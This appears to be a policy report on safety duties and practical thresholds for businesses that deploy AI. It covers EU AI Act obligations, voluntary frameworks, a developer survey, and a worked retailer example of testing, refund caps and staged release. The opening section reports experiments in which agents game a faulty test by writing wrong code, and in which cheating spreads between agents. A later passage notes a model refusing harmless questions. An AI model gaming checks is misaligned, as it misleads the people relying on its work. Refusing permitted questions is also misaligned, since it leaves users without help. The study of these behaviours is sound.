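The setup matters even more when several agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, testing whether AI agents learn reward hacking (cheating to pass an automated check) from one another.

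Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, where any code that passed the visible tests was automatically labeled as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

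Some problems may lead to more cheating than others, which could explain part of that difference. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record and varied their number. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. The starting rate of 44% was partly a result of the setup. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do so. Without that statement, and with an empty record, 4 of 68 team agents cheated. A software firm could easily include such a statement in its own instructions.

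In one experiment, cheating continued even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the code of six neighbors. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted records, because Vaid did not randomly choose which agents had cheating neighbors beyond the first. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem. None of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated, although their networks had a planted cheater too.

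The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a deliberately faulty test, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often agents handling refunds would cheat. The experiments are still strong evidence that a firm can't assume a team of identical agents will behave like one agent tested alone. The developer can't test the team for the firm, because it doesn't know how many agents the firm will use or what they will see of one another's work.

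### The 2024 review and what has changed

The Center for American Progress, a US policy institute, documented many of these gaps two years earlier. Its *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. The institute had recommended changes in February 2024, and six months later it found that none of the six companies had made them. Its most urgent requests were a way for end users to report problems to the developer, safety tools that are on by default, regular public figures on violations, and clear documentation for deployers.

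Documentation has improved the most. In 2024 the institute complained that deployers had to piece together safety advice from help forums, technical references and legal pages. OpenAI now has pages dedicated to safety advice, Anthropic's current policy specifies who must review high-risk recommendations, and EU law requires developers to inform businesses that build on their models.

Safety tools have changed less. In 2024 all six companies offered them, but only Microsoft reviewed and approved requests to weaken its abuse monitoring. Anthropic now runs real-time safeguards itself, and in some fields customers who need them loosened must apply. But these safeguards focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI still recommends its moderation tool for ordinary unsafe content rather than requiring it.

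The institute wanted public reports to include how often deployers and end users broke the rules and what developers did about it. The newer laws in California and New York focus on catastrophic risk, so they don't require this information.

End users can still have trouble reporting a problem to the developer. In 2024, Snapchat's My AI ran on OpenAI's technology, but people using it could send in-app reports of bad answers only to Snapchat. Anthropic's current policy gives users an email address for reporting inaccurate or harmful outputs, and those users include customers of other companies' products. But the notice that a chatbot is an AI doesn't have to identify Anthropic or Claude, so a customer who gets dangerous advice from the bicycle shop's assistant may not know which developer to tell.

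## The guidance addressed to deployers, and why it is thinner

Businesses can find hundreds of pages of advice on using AI safely. EU law sets duties for deployers, several governments publish voluntary guidance, and a company can pay an auditor to certify its AI management against an international standard. Most of this material tells a business to assess its risks, test its system and keep a person in charge. Very little of it specifies how bad a test result has to be before the business should stop, the kind of limit that a developer's capability threshold is meant to set.

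### What EU law requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. The bicycle shop is therefore the deployer under the Act, and the software firm that built its assistant is a *provider*.

The heaviest duties concern *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, education or access to essential services. Others are safety components of regulated products. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer of a high-risk system must:

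- follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months
- tell workers before using the system on them, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider

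The article also requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. They must also tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Like the developers' rules, this one applies before anyone has proof. But OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold unless it can rule that out, while a deployer can keep using the system until it has reason to worry. A business that never checks its system is unlikely to find such a reason, so the rule depends heavily on the monitoring duty.

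None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect six days earlier, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a system already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies it, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

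| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | Providers and deployers of any AI system | February 2, 2025; weakened in July 2026 |
| Duties of a general-purpose model's provider | Firms that modify a model very heavily | August 2, 2025 |
| Tell people about certain uses of AI | Providers and deployers | August 2, 2026 |
| Do not use AI to make child abuse material or intimate images without consent | Deployers that use a system for that purpose | December 2, 2026 |
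| High-risk duties for listed uses | Deployers and providers | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products | Deployers and providers | August 2, 2028 |

A customer-service assistant is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the shop currently has very little to do. *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026) describes the transparency rules as mandatory for both providers and deployers, but they mostly require the software firm to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI. The training duty has become weaker. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that companies originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to "support the development" of that knowledge and need not guarantee any particular level.

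A deployer can take on a provider's duties by changing what a system is for. Suppose the shop's manager starts using the customer-service assistant to rank job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use, and under the Act, a business that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. From December 2027, the shop could have to meet the same documentation, testing and risk management requirements as a company that builds hiring software. A business can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying one.

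Changing the model itself is much less likely to add duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a firm as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) for each token of text. For a firm that fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, the comparison is:

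- the firm's fine-tuning: 6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 operations
- a third of a 10^25-operation model: about 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The firm is below the threshold by a factor of about 550,000, so it avoids paperwork it could not handle. But even a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and the model rules then require no one to repeat the developer's safety tests on the new version.

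Fines also depend on the company's size. For most breaches, the maximum for a large company is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, while for a small business it is the lower of the two. A firm with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000 for such a breach.

The law's own guidance is incomplete. In July, the Future of Privacy Forum was still waiting for the Commission's final advice on reporting serious incidents, and several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise certain systems. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. As of July it had published only a draft, so a business could not be sure which category its systems were in.

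### The voluntary guidance

Outside the EU, and for most low-risk uses inside it, the guidance for deployers is voluntary. The best-known American document is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), first published in January 2023. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It leaves each organization to decide how much risk to tolerate, but it does call for organizations to decide whether to proceed with a system and to have a way to switch it off if its performance is inconsistent with its intended use.

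NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, with 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions. One of the risks is "confabulation", or false statements presented confidently, which the bicycle shop should worry about when its assistant discusses refunds. The profile also covers biological weapons and environmental damage, so a shop owner with little time must first work out which actions are relevant.

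ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, describes how to run an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews a company uses to control its AI. The company sets its own risk criteria, assesses its AI systems against them, and compares its safeguards with a reference list of 38 controls. An outside auditor can certify that the company meets the standard. Certification is evidence that the company follows a suitable process, but two certified companies could tolerate very different error rates.

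Despite its title, *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, is written for model providers. In AI policy, "deployment" often means releasing a model rather than using one. Providers choose their type of model and release on the nonprofit's website, which then generates a list of practices. The guidance describes application developers as crucial to anticipating the risks of particular uses, and leaves them to evaluate those risks.

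Some governments have tried to reach smaller firms. Australia's National AI Centre published its Guidance for AI Adoption in October 2025, which reduced an earlier set of ten guardrails to six practices. It has a short version for organizations that are just starting and a longer one for technical staff, and it comes with templates for an AI policy and a register of AI systems. In late 2024 the British government consulted on AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment questionnaire for small and medium-sized firms that draws on ISO 42001, NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act. Britain's cybersecurity code for AI, from January 2025, has 13 principles and separates the duties of developers from those of "system operators", the businesses that put a system to use.

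Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, addresses organizations that use AI agents, whether or not they built them. It comes closest to a developer's framework in recommending that organizations limit an agent's tools and access before it starts work. It also recommends that people approve significant actions, particularly those that are hard to reverse. A shop's assistant, for example, could look up orders freely but need an employee's approval to issue a refund.

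The table compares these documents with the main parts of a developer's framework.

| Guidance | Named harms | Thresholds | Tests | Matched safeguards | Stop rule | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk deployers | By area of use | Legal category of use | Monitoring; provider does most testing | Oversight and logs, following instructions | Suspend use if there is reason to see a risk | Notices to authorities and people affected |
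| NIST framework and AI profile | 12 risks | Organization decides | Methods suggested | Actions listed for each risk | Switch-off process; organization sets the trigger | Voluntary |
| ISO 42001 | Organization identifies them | Organization decides | Organization chooses | 38 reference controls | No specific trigger | Optional certificate |
| Partnership on AI | Mainly for model providers | None for deployers | Use-specific tests left to application developers | Providers document safe use | None for deployers | By providers |
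| UK cybersecurity code | Security threats | Organization decides | Security testing | Based on the threats identified | Incident and recovery plans | None |
| Australian adoption guidance | Organization identifies them | Organization decides | Before use and afterward | Based on the risks identified | Ability to override; no specific trigger | Tell people about AI use |
| Singapore agent framework | Errors, unauthorized actions and others | Human approval for significant actions | Of agents alone and together | Limits on tools and access | Ability to take an agent offline | None |

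Most of the parts are present somewhere. The weakest column is thresholds, where the usual answer is that the organization should decide.

### The case that deployers already have enough

One could reasonably object to calling this a gap. The table already lists more than a small firm has time to read, and another document might make the firm's position worse.

Existing law also covers many of the harms. Data protection law applies if the assistant shows one customer another's address, and discrimination law applies to a biased hiring tool, whether or not AI was involved. In one case, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after traveling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered it to pay about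 812 Canadian dollars. A court elsewhere might also hold the bicycle shop responsible for its assistant's false promise about refunds.

A developer's thresholds for catastrophic abilities wouldn't help the shop either. Hardly anyone would read a public risk report from a shop with eight employees.

These are good arguments against copying the developers' documents, and they show that most of the last column in the table is not a serious complaint. They are less convincing as evidence that deployers have what they need. The Air Canada decision established who pays when a chatbot makes a false promise, but it gave businesses no guidance on how many questions to try before putting a chatbot online, or how many wrong answers should keep it off. A shop has no use for a threshold about weapons, but Singapore's advice on approving significant actions also calls for a safeguard under a stated condition,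 and a shop can follow it without a laboratory.

Most developers' thresholds have no numbers, so it would also be unfair to fault the guidance for deployers merely for lacking them. But developers have specialists who turn a vague worry into a written threshold, which they publish for others to criticize. The guidance for deployers mostly leaves readers to write thresholds themselves. They have too few worked examples for particular uses, and the shortage is greatest for small firms whose use of AI is too ordinary to count as high-risk.

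### What people who build on models report

The best evidence about how firms cope comes from Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025). *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* studies software engineers who build products on models that someone else trained. The researchers analyzed interviews of about an hour with 16 practitioners, then surveyed 86 others about the problems that came up. They also sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, by type of failure.

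The survey asked how far respondents agreed that each of 11 problems was a challenge. These are eight of them.

| Challenge | Average score out of 5 | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor documentation of models and data | 4.26 | 84% |
| Too few people with the right skills | 4.26 | 83% |
| Gaps in technical knowledge | 4.21 | 86% |
| No adequate monitoring systems | 4.20 | 85% |
| No adequate tests or benchmarks | 4.09 | 85% |
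| Unclear or missing safety policies | 4.01 | 79% |
| Too little money or time | 4.00 | 74% |
| Safety measures that reduce performance | 3.72 | 64% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the primary challenge is insufficient guidance from policy and regulation. The interviews give some support for this, since the problem came up at every stage of development. One engineer had to follow a rule against "untrusted" outside software, but the rule did not define "untrusted". Another complained that "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough". In the survey, however, unclear policy ranked ninth of the 11 challenges. Four in five respondents still called it a problem, which supports the claim that guidance is lacking but does not show that this is the biggest challenge. The scores are also too close together to rank the challenges with much confidence, and interviewees had already complained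 about every item on the list.

About half of the incidents involved an unreliable model, and 31% involved people using a system irresponsibly, outside its purpose or with too much trust in its answers. Yet survey respondents rated that second group of risks as the least important of the eight in the survey. Developers can also do the least to prevent these risks, because they depend on how the product is presented and who uses it. The database includes self-driving cars and contains only reported incidents, so these shares do not measure how often an ordinary chatbot fails.

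A shortage of expertise cannot explain every precaution that firms neglect. Respondents collected users' feedback about safety less often than they did anything else on the list, and about 13% never did it, although asking customers to report bad answers is cheap and does not require a specialist.

The study's participants build AI software, and many of them adapt models, so it covers businesses like the software firm but not those like the bicycle shop. The interviewees were also a small group of volunteers. The researchers contacted 667 people through the model-sharing site Hugging Face, interviewed 13 of them and five more recruited through their own contacts, and later discarded two interviews. The study predates the Australian and Singaporean guidance.

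There is less evidence about firms that only buy AI products. *Why Small Businesses Must Not Get Left Behind In The AI Boom* (Stewart Gloster and Bruce, 2025) cites a survey in which only one in ten small and medium-sized businesses in places such as Britain, Ireland and Canada regularly used tools like ChatGPT. That figure is old for this field and measures how many firms use AI, not what precautions they take. If adoption has since grown quickly, many owners have probably had little time to learn what can go wrong.

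### Why the guidance is thinner

Governments and nonprofits have concentrated on the largest models. California's frontier law puts its main duties on large developers, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, builds on state laws like California's. In the EU, the Code of Practice for general-purpose models came out in July 2025, more than two years before most deployers will have any duties for high-risk systems.

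But a lack of attention can't be the whole explanation. The AI Act has an entire article on deployers. The EU postponed it partly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Writing rules for thousands of different uses has been slow.

That difficulty is probably the most important reason for the missing thresholds. A developer can describe one dangerous ability and test each new model for it. But a single acceptable error rate for chatbots would be far too strict for some businesses or far too lax for others, because a wrong answer about opening hours wastes a bicycle shop customer's trip, while a wrong answer about a drug dose could kill someone. Partnership on AI leaves use-specific evaluation to application developers, and NIST leaves risk tolerance to the organization, for much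 the same reason. The difficulty does not explain why so few documents work through a problem that thousands of shops have in roughly the same form, such as an assistant that handles returns, from the harm to the test to the stopping point.

Poor documentation tied for the highest score in Gao and colleagues' survey, which is direct evidence that it hinders deployers. One interviewee said the public benchmarks often did not match the tasks that mattered to the project. Better documentation would help a software firm choose a model and design its tests. It would help much less with the shop's refund problem, because no developer knows the shop's return policy.

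The survey also supports the cost of expertise as an explanation, since 83% agreed that they had too few skilled people and 74% that they lacked money or time. An engineer at a small company said there was no big budget for this work. Unlike large organizations, small ones can't fill in what general guidance leaves out. For example, one interviewee's employer requires staff to encrypt data before transferring it, while another's small team has only a spoken agreement that devices with sensitive data stay in the office. Cost explains why a small firm doesn't write its own procedure, but not why a government or trade association, which could spread the cost over many firms, hasn't written one for it.

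Unclear liability is a harder explanation to assess. The roles are confusing, because the software firm is a provider under the AI Act, a deployer in much of the research, and may change category again if it modifies the system. In 2025 the European Commission also dropped a proposed directive on AI liability. But the Air Canada case suggests that liability is sometimes simple and falls on the business that put the chatbot in front of the customer. A revised EU directive on defective products, which expressly covers software, is due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It could clarify the software firm's position on injuries, though not on refunds. Gao and colleagues asked about unclear policies, not about who pays for harm, so their survey can't show that uncertainty over liability keeps anyone from writing guidance.

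Finally, developers may have little reason to write this guidance. They know their models best, but a detailed standard for shop assistants would cost them money, might expose them to complaints if it proved wrong, and would mostly prevent losses that fall on their customers. Anthropic's rules for customers, which set no standard of accuracy, are consistent with this. But developers earn more when customers trust AI with important work, and OpenAI publishes free safety advice. The explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from who bears the costs.

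### Proposals to close the gap

The most prominent recent proposal comes from a developer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on October 21, 2026, sets out a cybersecurity plan that calls on governments to require frontier developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI defines deployers as organizations that "serve models or AI-based applications to end users". This definition covers the software firm, which EU law would call a provider, and probably the bicycle shop.

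Dividing the work by control is sensible because OpenAI cannot change the shop's weak password or stop the shop from giving the assistant access to every customer's address, and the shop cannot stop someone from stealing OpenAI's weights. Good basic security practice is also fairly well established, so a law would not have to wait for new research. For a deployer, though, a security duty would not address most of the everyday harms, since a perfectly secure assistant can still promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer. A duty to "secure" a system is also as open-ended as the guidance in the table until someone specifies what a business with eight employees has to do.

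OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome. It published the plan three months after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, and a rule that covers everyone spreads responsibility more widely. That interest is not a reason to reject the plan, particularly since OpenAI lists frontier developers first, but lawmakers should ensure that a duty on deployers doesn't become an excuse for developers whose models misbehave.

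Many small organizations would need someone else to do the work. TechInformed describes an earlier OpenAI plan, from April 2026, to bring advanced cyber models to hospitals, school districts and water utilities through managed security providers, because they often lack the capacity to run the models themselves. This arrangement could also help a shop, but it moves much of the responsibility for oversight to the provider. If a provider looks after 300 shops and makes a mistake, all 300 may have the same problem.

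Gao and colleagues recommend a checklist of specific actions for each stage of development, which policymakers and researchers would keep up to date. They would pair it with a lightweight certificate in several tiers, awarded through automated tests. Although developers have been moving away from lists of controls, a list may suit a small firm better, because an employee without special training can follow one but can't write or judge a long safety argument. The list has to be well designed, since previous research found that Deon, an existing checklist for AI ethics, was not easy for this kind of developer to use. The certificate is riskier because an automated test would check the software firm's product but not the return policy that each shop enters, and a shop owner might take the certificate as proof that both were fine.

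Stewart Gloster and Bruce want large AI companies and investors to pay for training and support. They argue that much of the free training on offer does not help a small business buy and set up AI safely. They point to the Cyber Readiness Institute, a company-backed nonprofit that gives small firms free security tools, as a model that others could expand or copy for AI. They also propose that civil society groups assess products and audit systems. If a thorough review of the shop assistant cost $20,000, no single shop would pay for it, but 500 shops could share it for $40 each. Reviewers would need some independence from their funders, because a reviewer that depends on AI companies may be reluctant to tell a shop not to buy.

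Lawmakers' help for smaller companies has so far gone mainly to those that build AI. The July amendments to the AI Act let companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets use simplified technical documentation. The same companies get priority in regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test systems under supervision. These measures could help the software firm, but the shop has no technical documentation to simplify. The amendments also give the Commission and member states a role in publishing practical examples of how to meet the training duty. If those examples cover specific tasks, such as checking a chatbot's answers about returns, they could be more useful to a shop than the duty itself.

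A smaller change would address the complaint with the most support in the survey. For specialized models that anyone can download, Partnership on AI recommends detailed documentation on limitations and safe use but doesn't include it in the minimum. Including it would take a model's developer little work, because the developer already has most of the information, and every firm that builds on the model would be spared rediscovering it.

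The bicycle shop could learn from a checklist or a better manual to test its assistant with questions about refunds. But it would have to work out for itself how many wrong answers it can accept, because that depends on what a mistaken refund costs and whether an employee would catch it first.

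## How a small business can set its own thresholds and safeguards

A small firm can use simple arithmetic and parts of the developers' procedure to work out how many mistakes it can accept. This example uses an invented retailer and invented figures. The retailer sells camping equipment online, has 40 employees and handles 20,000 customer conversations a month. A software firm has sold it an AI agent that answers questions, looks up orders and can issue refunds.

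About 2,000 of the monthly conversations include a refund request. In 1,700 of them, the customer asks for $50 or less, and the average request is $30. The other 300 requests average $250.

The retailer goes through eight steps, most of which have a counterpart in the developers' frameworks.

| Step | Developers' counterpart | Published guidance or practice |
|---|---|---|
| List uses and permissions | None, since developers can't know every use | Singapore's agent framework: limit tools and access before the agent starts work |
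| Name the harms | Threat models | NIST's 12 risks of generative AI |
| Set a limit for each harm | Capability thresholds | NIST: each organization decides how much risk to tolerate |
| Test | Tests against the thresholds | Singapore: test agents alone and together |
| Add safeguards | Safeguards matched to the thresholds | Singapore: people approve significant actions |
| Release in stages | Early access for trusted testers | Utah's pilots of AI prescribing |
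| Monitor | Monitoring of accounts and internal use | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems: monitor, and keep logs for six months |
| Decide who can switch it off | Conditions for halting deployment | NIST: have a way to switch a system off |

The most useful practice to borrow from the developers' frameworks is writing down each limit before seeing any test results, while nobody has a launch date to protect. The retailer doesn't need thresholds about weapons, security for model weights it doesn't hold, or a public risk report. It can also take away the agent's permission to do something, whereas a developer can't easily remove a dangerous ability from a model.

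### Listing uses and permissions

The retailer needs a list like the one Utah may soon require hospitals to keep. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law under which a hospital would answer six questions in writing about each AI tool: which version is running, what class of system it is, which patients it serves, who may act on its output and who must review it, who hears about failures, and who answers legal claims. The retailer could answer the same questions, with "customers" in place of "patients", on one page.

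The retailer adds a list of permissions. The agent can read the product pages and the returns policy. It can open an order only when the customer has logged in to the account that placed it. It can send a refund only to the original card, only once per order, and never for more than the customer paid. It can't see the customer list, change an address or create a discount code.

Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because a persistent customer may find a way around them if they appear only in the agent's instructions. For machinery, Anthropic likewise requires something other than the model to enforce limits on speed and force.

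Gao and colleagues found that engineers who build on other companies' models were generally well aware of safety concerns, but often took inadequate precautions while preparing a project and choosing a model.

### Naming the harms and setting limits

The retailer writes down what could go wrong, what one failure would cost, and whether anyone would notice.

| Harm | Cost of one failure | Who would notice | Limit |
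|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong delivery date or product detail | About $5 in staff time | Usually the customer | 2% of conversations |
| Refund paid that the customer isn't owed | $30 or $250 on average | Possibly nobody | $700 a month |
| Refund refused that the customer is owed | The same, but the customer loses it | Customers who know the policy | 1% of refund requests |
| Another customer's address revealed | Possible danger to that person | Possibly nobody | None acceptable |
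| Advice that it is safe to use a gas stove inside a tent | Possible death from carbon monoxide | Everyone, too late | None acceptable |

The $700 limit becomes a failure rate once the retailer adds up what customers request each month:

1,700 × $30 + 300 × $250 = $126,000

If mistakes are equally likely for small and large requests, the agent can wrongly pay no more than about 0.56% of them ($700 ÷ $126,000).

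When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the retailer saves money, so an owner who looked only at the accounts would set no limit on wrong refusals.

The retailer also needs a baseline, as developers do, which it can get by rechecking the last 300 refunds its employees handled. If the employees wrongly paid 1% of those, a limit of 0.56% for the agent is stricter than the staff's own error rate. The stricter limit may still be sensible, because someone who finds a trick that works on the agent can repeat it all night or post it online.

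Calculating a limit is harder for businesses whose mistakes could cause more serious harm than it is for the retailer, which can put a price on most of its mistakes. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, asking whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," Anderson said.

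### How many tests are enough

Suppose the agent gets through 300 test conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have had only about a 5% chance of doing that:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The retailer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 tests can't show that. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the retailer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure:

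0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests. The last column of the table assumes an employee needs three minutes to check each conversation.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a month at that rate | Time to check the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 2,000 | 1.5 hours |
| 300 | About 1% | 200 | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 20 | 150 hours |

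One employee would need nearly four weeks to check 3,000 tests, and even if the agent passed them all, it could still fail about 20 times a month. That many errors might be tolerable in answers about delivery dates, but not in advice about stoves.

If one test fails, the retailer needs about 475 tests in total, rather than 300, to get the same 1% bound. If it fixes the fault, it needs to test the fix on new conversations, not the same 300, because it designed the fix around those questions.

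The arithmetic works only if the tests resemble what customers really ask. A random sample of 300 old conversations would include only about 30 refund requests, so even if the model handled all of them correctly, its failure rate on refunds could still be as high as 10%. To check its 0.56% limit, the retailer needs about 540 refund tests without a failure (3 ÷ 0.0056). Old emails and chats are the best source because they include the angry, confused and misspelled requests that an employee inventing questions would probably leave out.

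The tests also have to be independent, meaning the result of one doesn't predict the result of another, so asking the same easy question 300 times wouldn't count as 300 tests.

### Rewording and repeating the questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how much repetition and rewording matter. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, and those in each group test the same skill with different names, details or order. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

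The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. If each of the four questions in a group were asked four times, the same models would get every answer right an estimated 86% of the time, on average.

The stricter measure also separated models that had looked similar. On a single try, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%. On whole groups, the scores were 63.0% and 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell further behind partly because it refused some harmless questions.

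Some drop is inevitable when 16 answers all have to be right. If the top five models' mistakes had been independent of one another, the drop would have been much larger:

0.969^16 ≈ 0.60

They did better than 60% because a model often fails the same question repeatedly and gets the others right every time. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Running the same 30 questions ten times instead of once may therefore add little to the retailer's estimate of how often the agent fails across its customers' questions.

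Testing different wordings of a question finds mistakes that repeating the same wording misses. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a group of four, it usually failed only one. A retailer that tests only one wording of "Can I return a tent I've used once?" could easily miss the wording that the agent gets wrong.

The retailer can use both kinds of test. It runs several hundred different refund requests to estimate the failure rate. Then it takes the 40 questions that matter most, writes each in four ways and runs each version four times, for 640 runs. Much of this can be automated, with an employee checking one answer per question and any other answers that disagree with it.

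Three other findings from the exam affect what the retailer should test:

- Many models can spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer, and less is cheaper. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on whole groups fell from 80.5% at high effort to 63.1% at low effort. The retailer should test the setting it will pay for.
- In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail. If the retailer allows 14 days for returning an opened stove and most shops allow 30, it should test that rule thoroughly.
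- About 73% of wrong answers were mistakes about what was in an image, which is a reason not to let the agent judge photos of damaged goods.

These percentages don't predict how the retailer's agent will perform. Kelly and colleagues kept questions that at least one model had failed, so ordinary questions may be easier. But each test question needed only one answer and no tools, while the agent has to find an order, apply the policy and send the money, and could fail at any step.

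### What caps and approval do when testing can't

Suppose the retailer has time for only 300 refund tests, and the agent passes them all. The failure rate could still be 1%. The expected loss, meaning the average over many months, is the amount requested multiplied by the failure rate:

$126,000 × 1% = $1,260

That is above the $700 limit. The retailer could run another 240 tests, or let the agent pay refunds of up to $50 and have an employee approve larger ones. The table shows the expected monthly loss at a failure rate of 1%.

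| Arrangement | Loss on small refunds | Loss on large refunds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays everything | $510 | $750 | $1,260 |
| Employee approves refunds over $50 and catches 80% of mistakes | $510 | $150 | $660 |
| Employee approves every refund without looking | $510 | $750 | $1,260 |

With a careful reviewer, 300 tests are enough to meet the limit. But approving 300 requests a month takes 20 hours at four minutes each. At $25 an hour, the retailer spends $500 to save $600, and if the true failure rate is well below 1%, it spends more than it saves.

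The better argument for these controls is that they limit losses in the worst month. An expected loss assumes a constant failure rate, but a new trick could make the agent pay every time. Customers request about $1,700 in small refunds on a normal day. If software stops all automatic refunds at $2,500 a day until an employee has looked at them, the agent can't pay out more than that on the first bad day, even if every payment is a mistake. The cap works even if the retailer doesn't know the failure rate. A thief who stayed just under it could still take about $800 a day on top of normal refunds, so the retailer also has to monitor them.

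The retailer tries to give the agent no opportunity to cause the two harms that have no acceptable rate. The agent can open only the logged-in customer's orders, so it can't reveal another customer's address. When a customer asks about stoves, it shows the manufacturer's warning word for word and passes further questions to an employee. The agent might not recognize every question about stoves, so ordinary software also adds the warning to any conversation with a customer who has bought one.

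Photos of damaged goods go to an employee too, because visual questions were the ones people did best on in the exam and the models did worst on. A second AI model would be a weaker check than an employee, because models from different companies often fail the same question. Kelly and colleagues describe one group in which 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

### Releasing in stages, as in Utah

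Tests can't reproduce everything customers do, so the retailer starts with close supervision and loosens it as evidence builds. Utah is trying this with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. Nolla Health's one-year pilot has three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The last column of the table shows how the retailer could copy them.

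| Stage | Utah's acne pilot | Invented retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 patients; a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it | 300 refunds; an employee approves each one |
| 2 | 500 patients; the system prescribes, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | 1,000 refunds of up to $50; an employee checks each one the next working day |
| 3 | A physician reviews a sample every week | An employee checks a random 100 small refunds every week |

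Nolla's system also has narrow permissions. It chooses from treatments that people have approved in advance, and it can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

Even if none of the first 100 patients received a seriously wrong prescription, the true rate of such errors could still be about 3%. After 600 patients without such an error, it could still be 0.5%, or one in 200. That rate may be acceptable for creams, since most mistakes with them are probably reversible, but it would be far too high for a drug that could kill someone.

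Each stage needs a rule about which disagreements between a reviewer and the AI system matter, because not all of them are serious errors. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, so a physician might disagree with about four of the first 100. Utah has such a rule in a separate pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains that reviewers score the risk of each disagreement using an established procedure, and that the next phase can't begin until the system has been consistently safe. The retailer could likewise treat a $3 postage error differently from a $250 refund for a tent that nobody returned.

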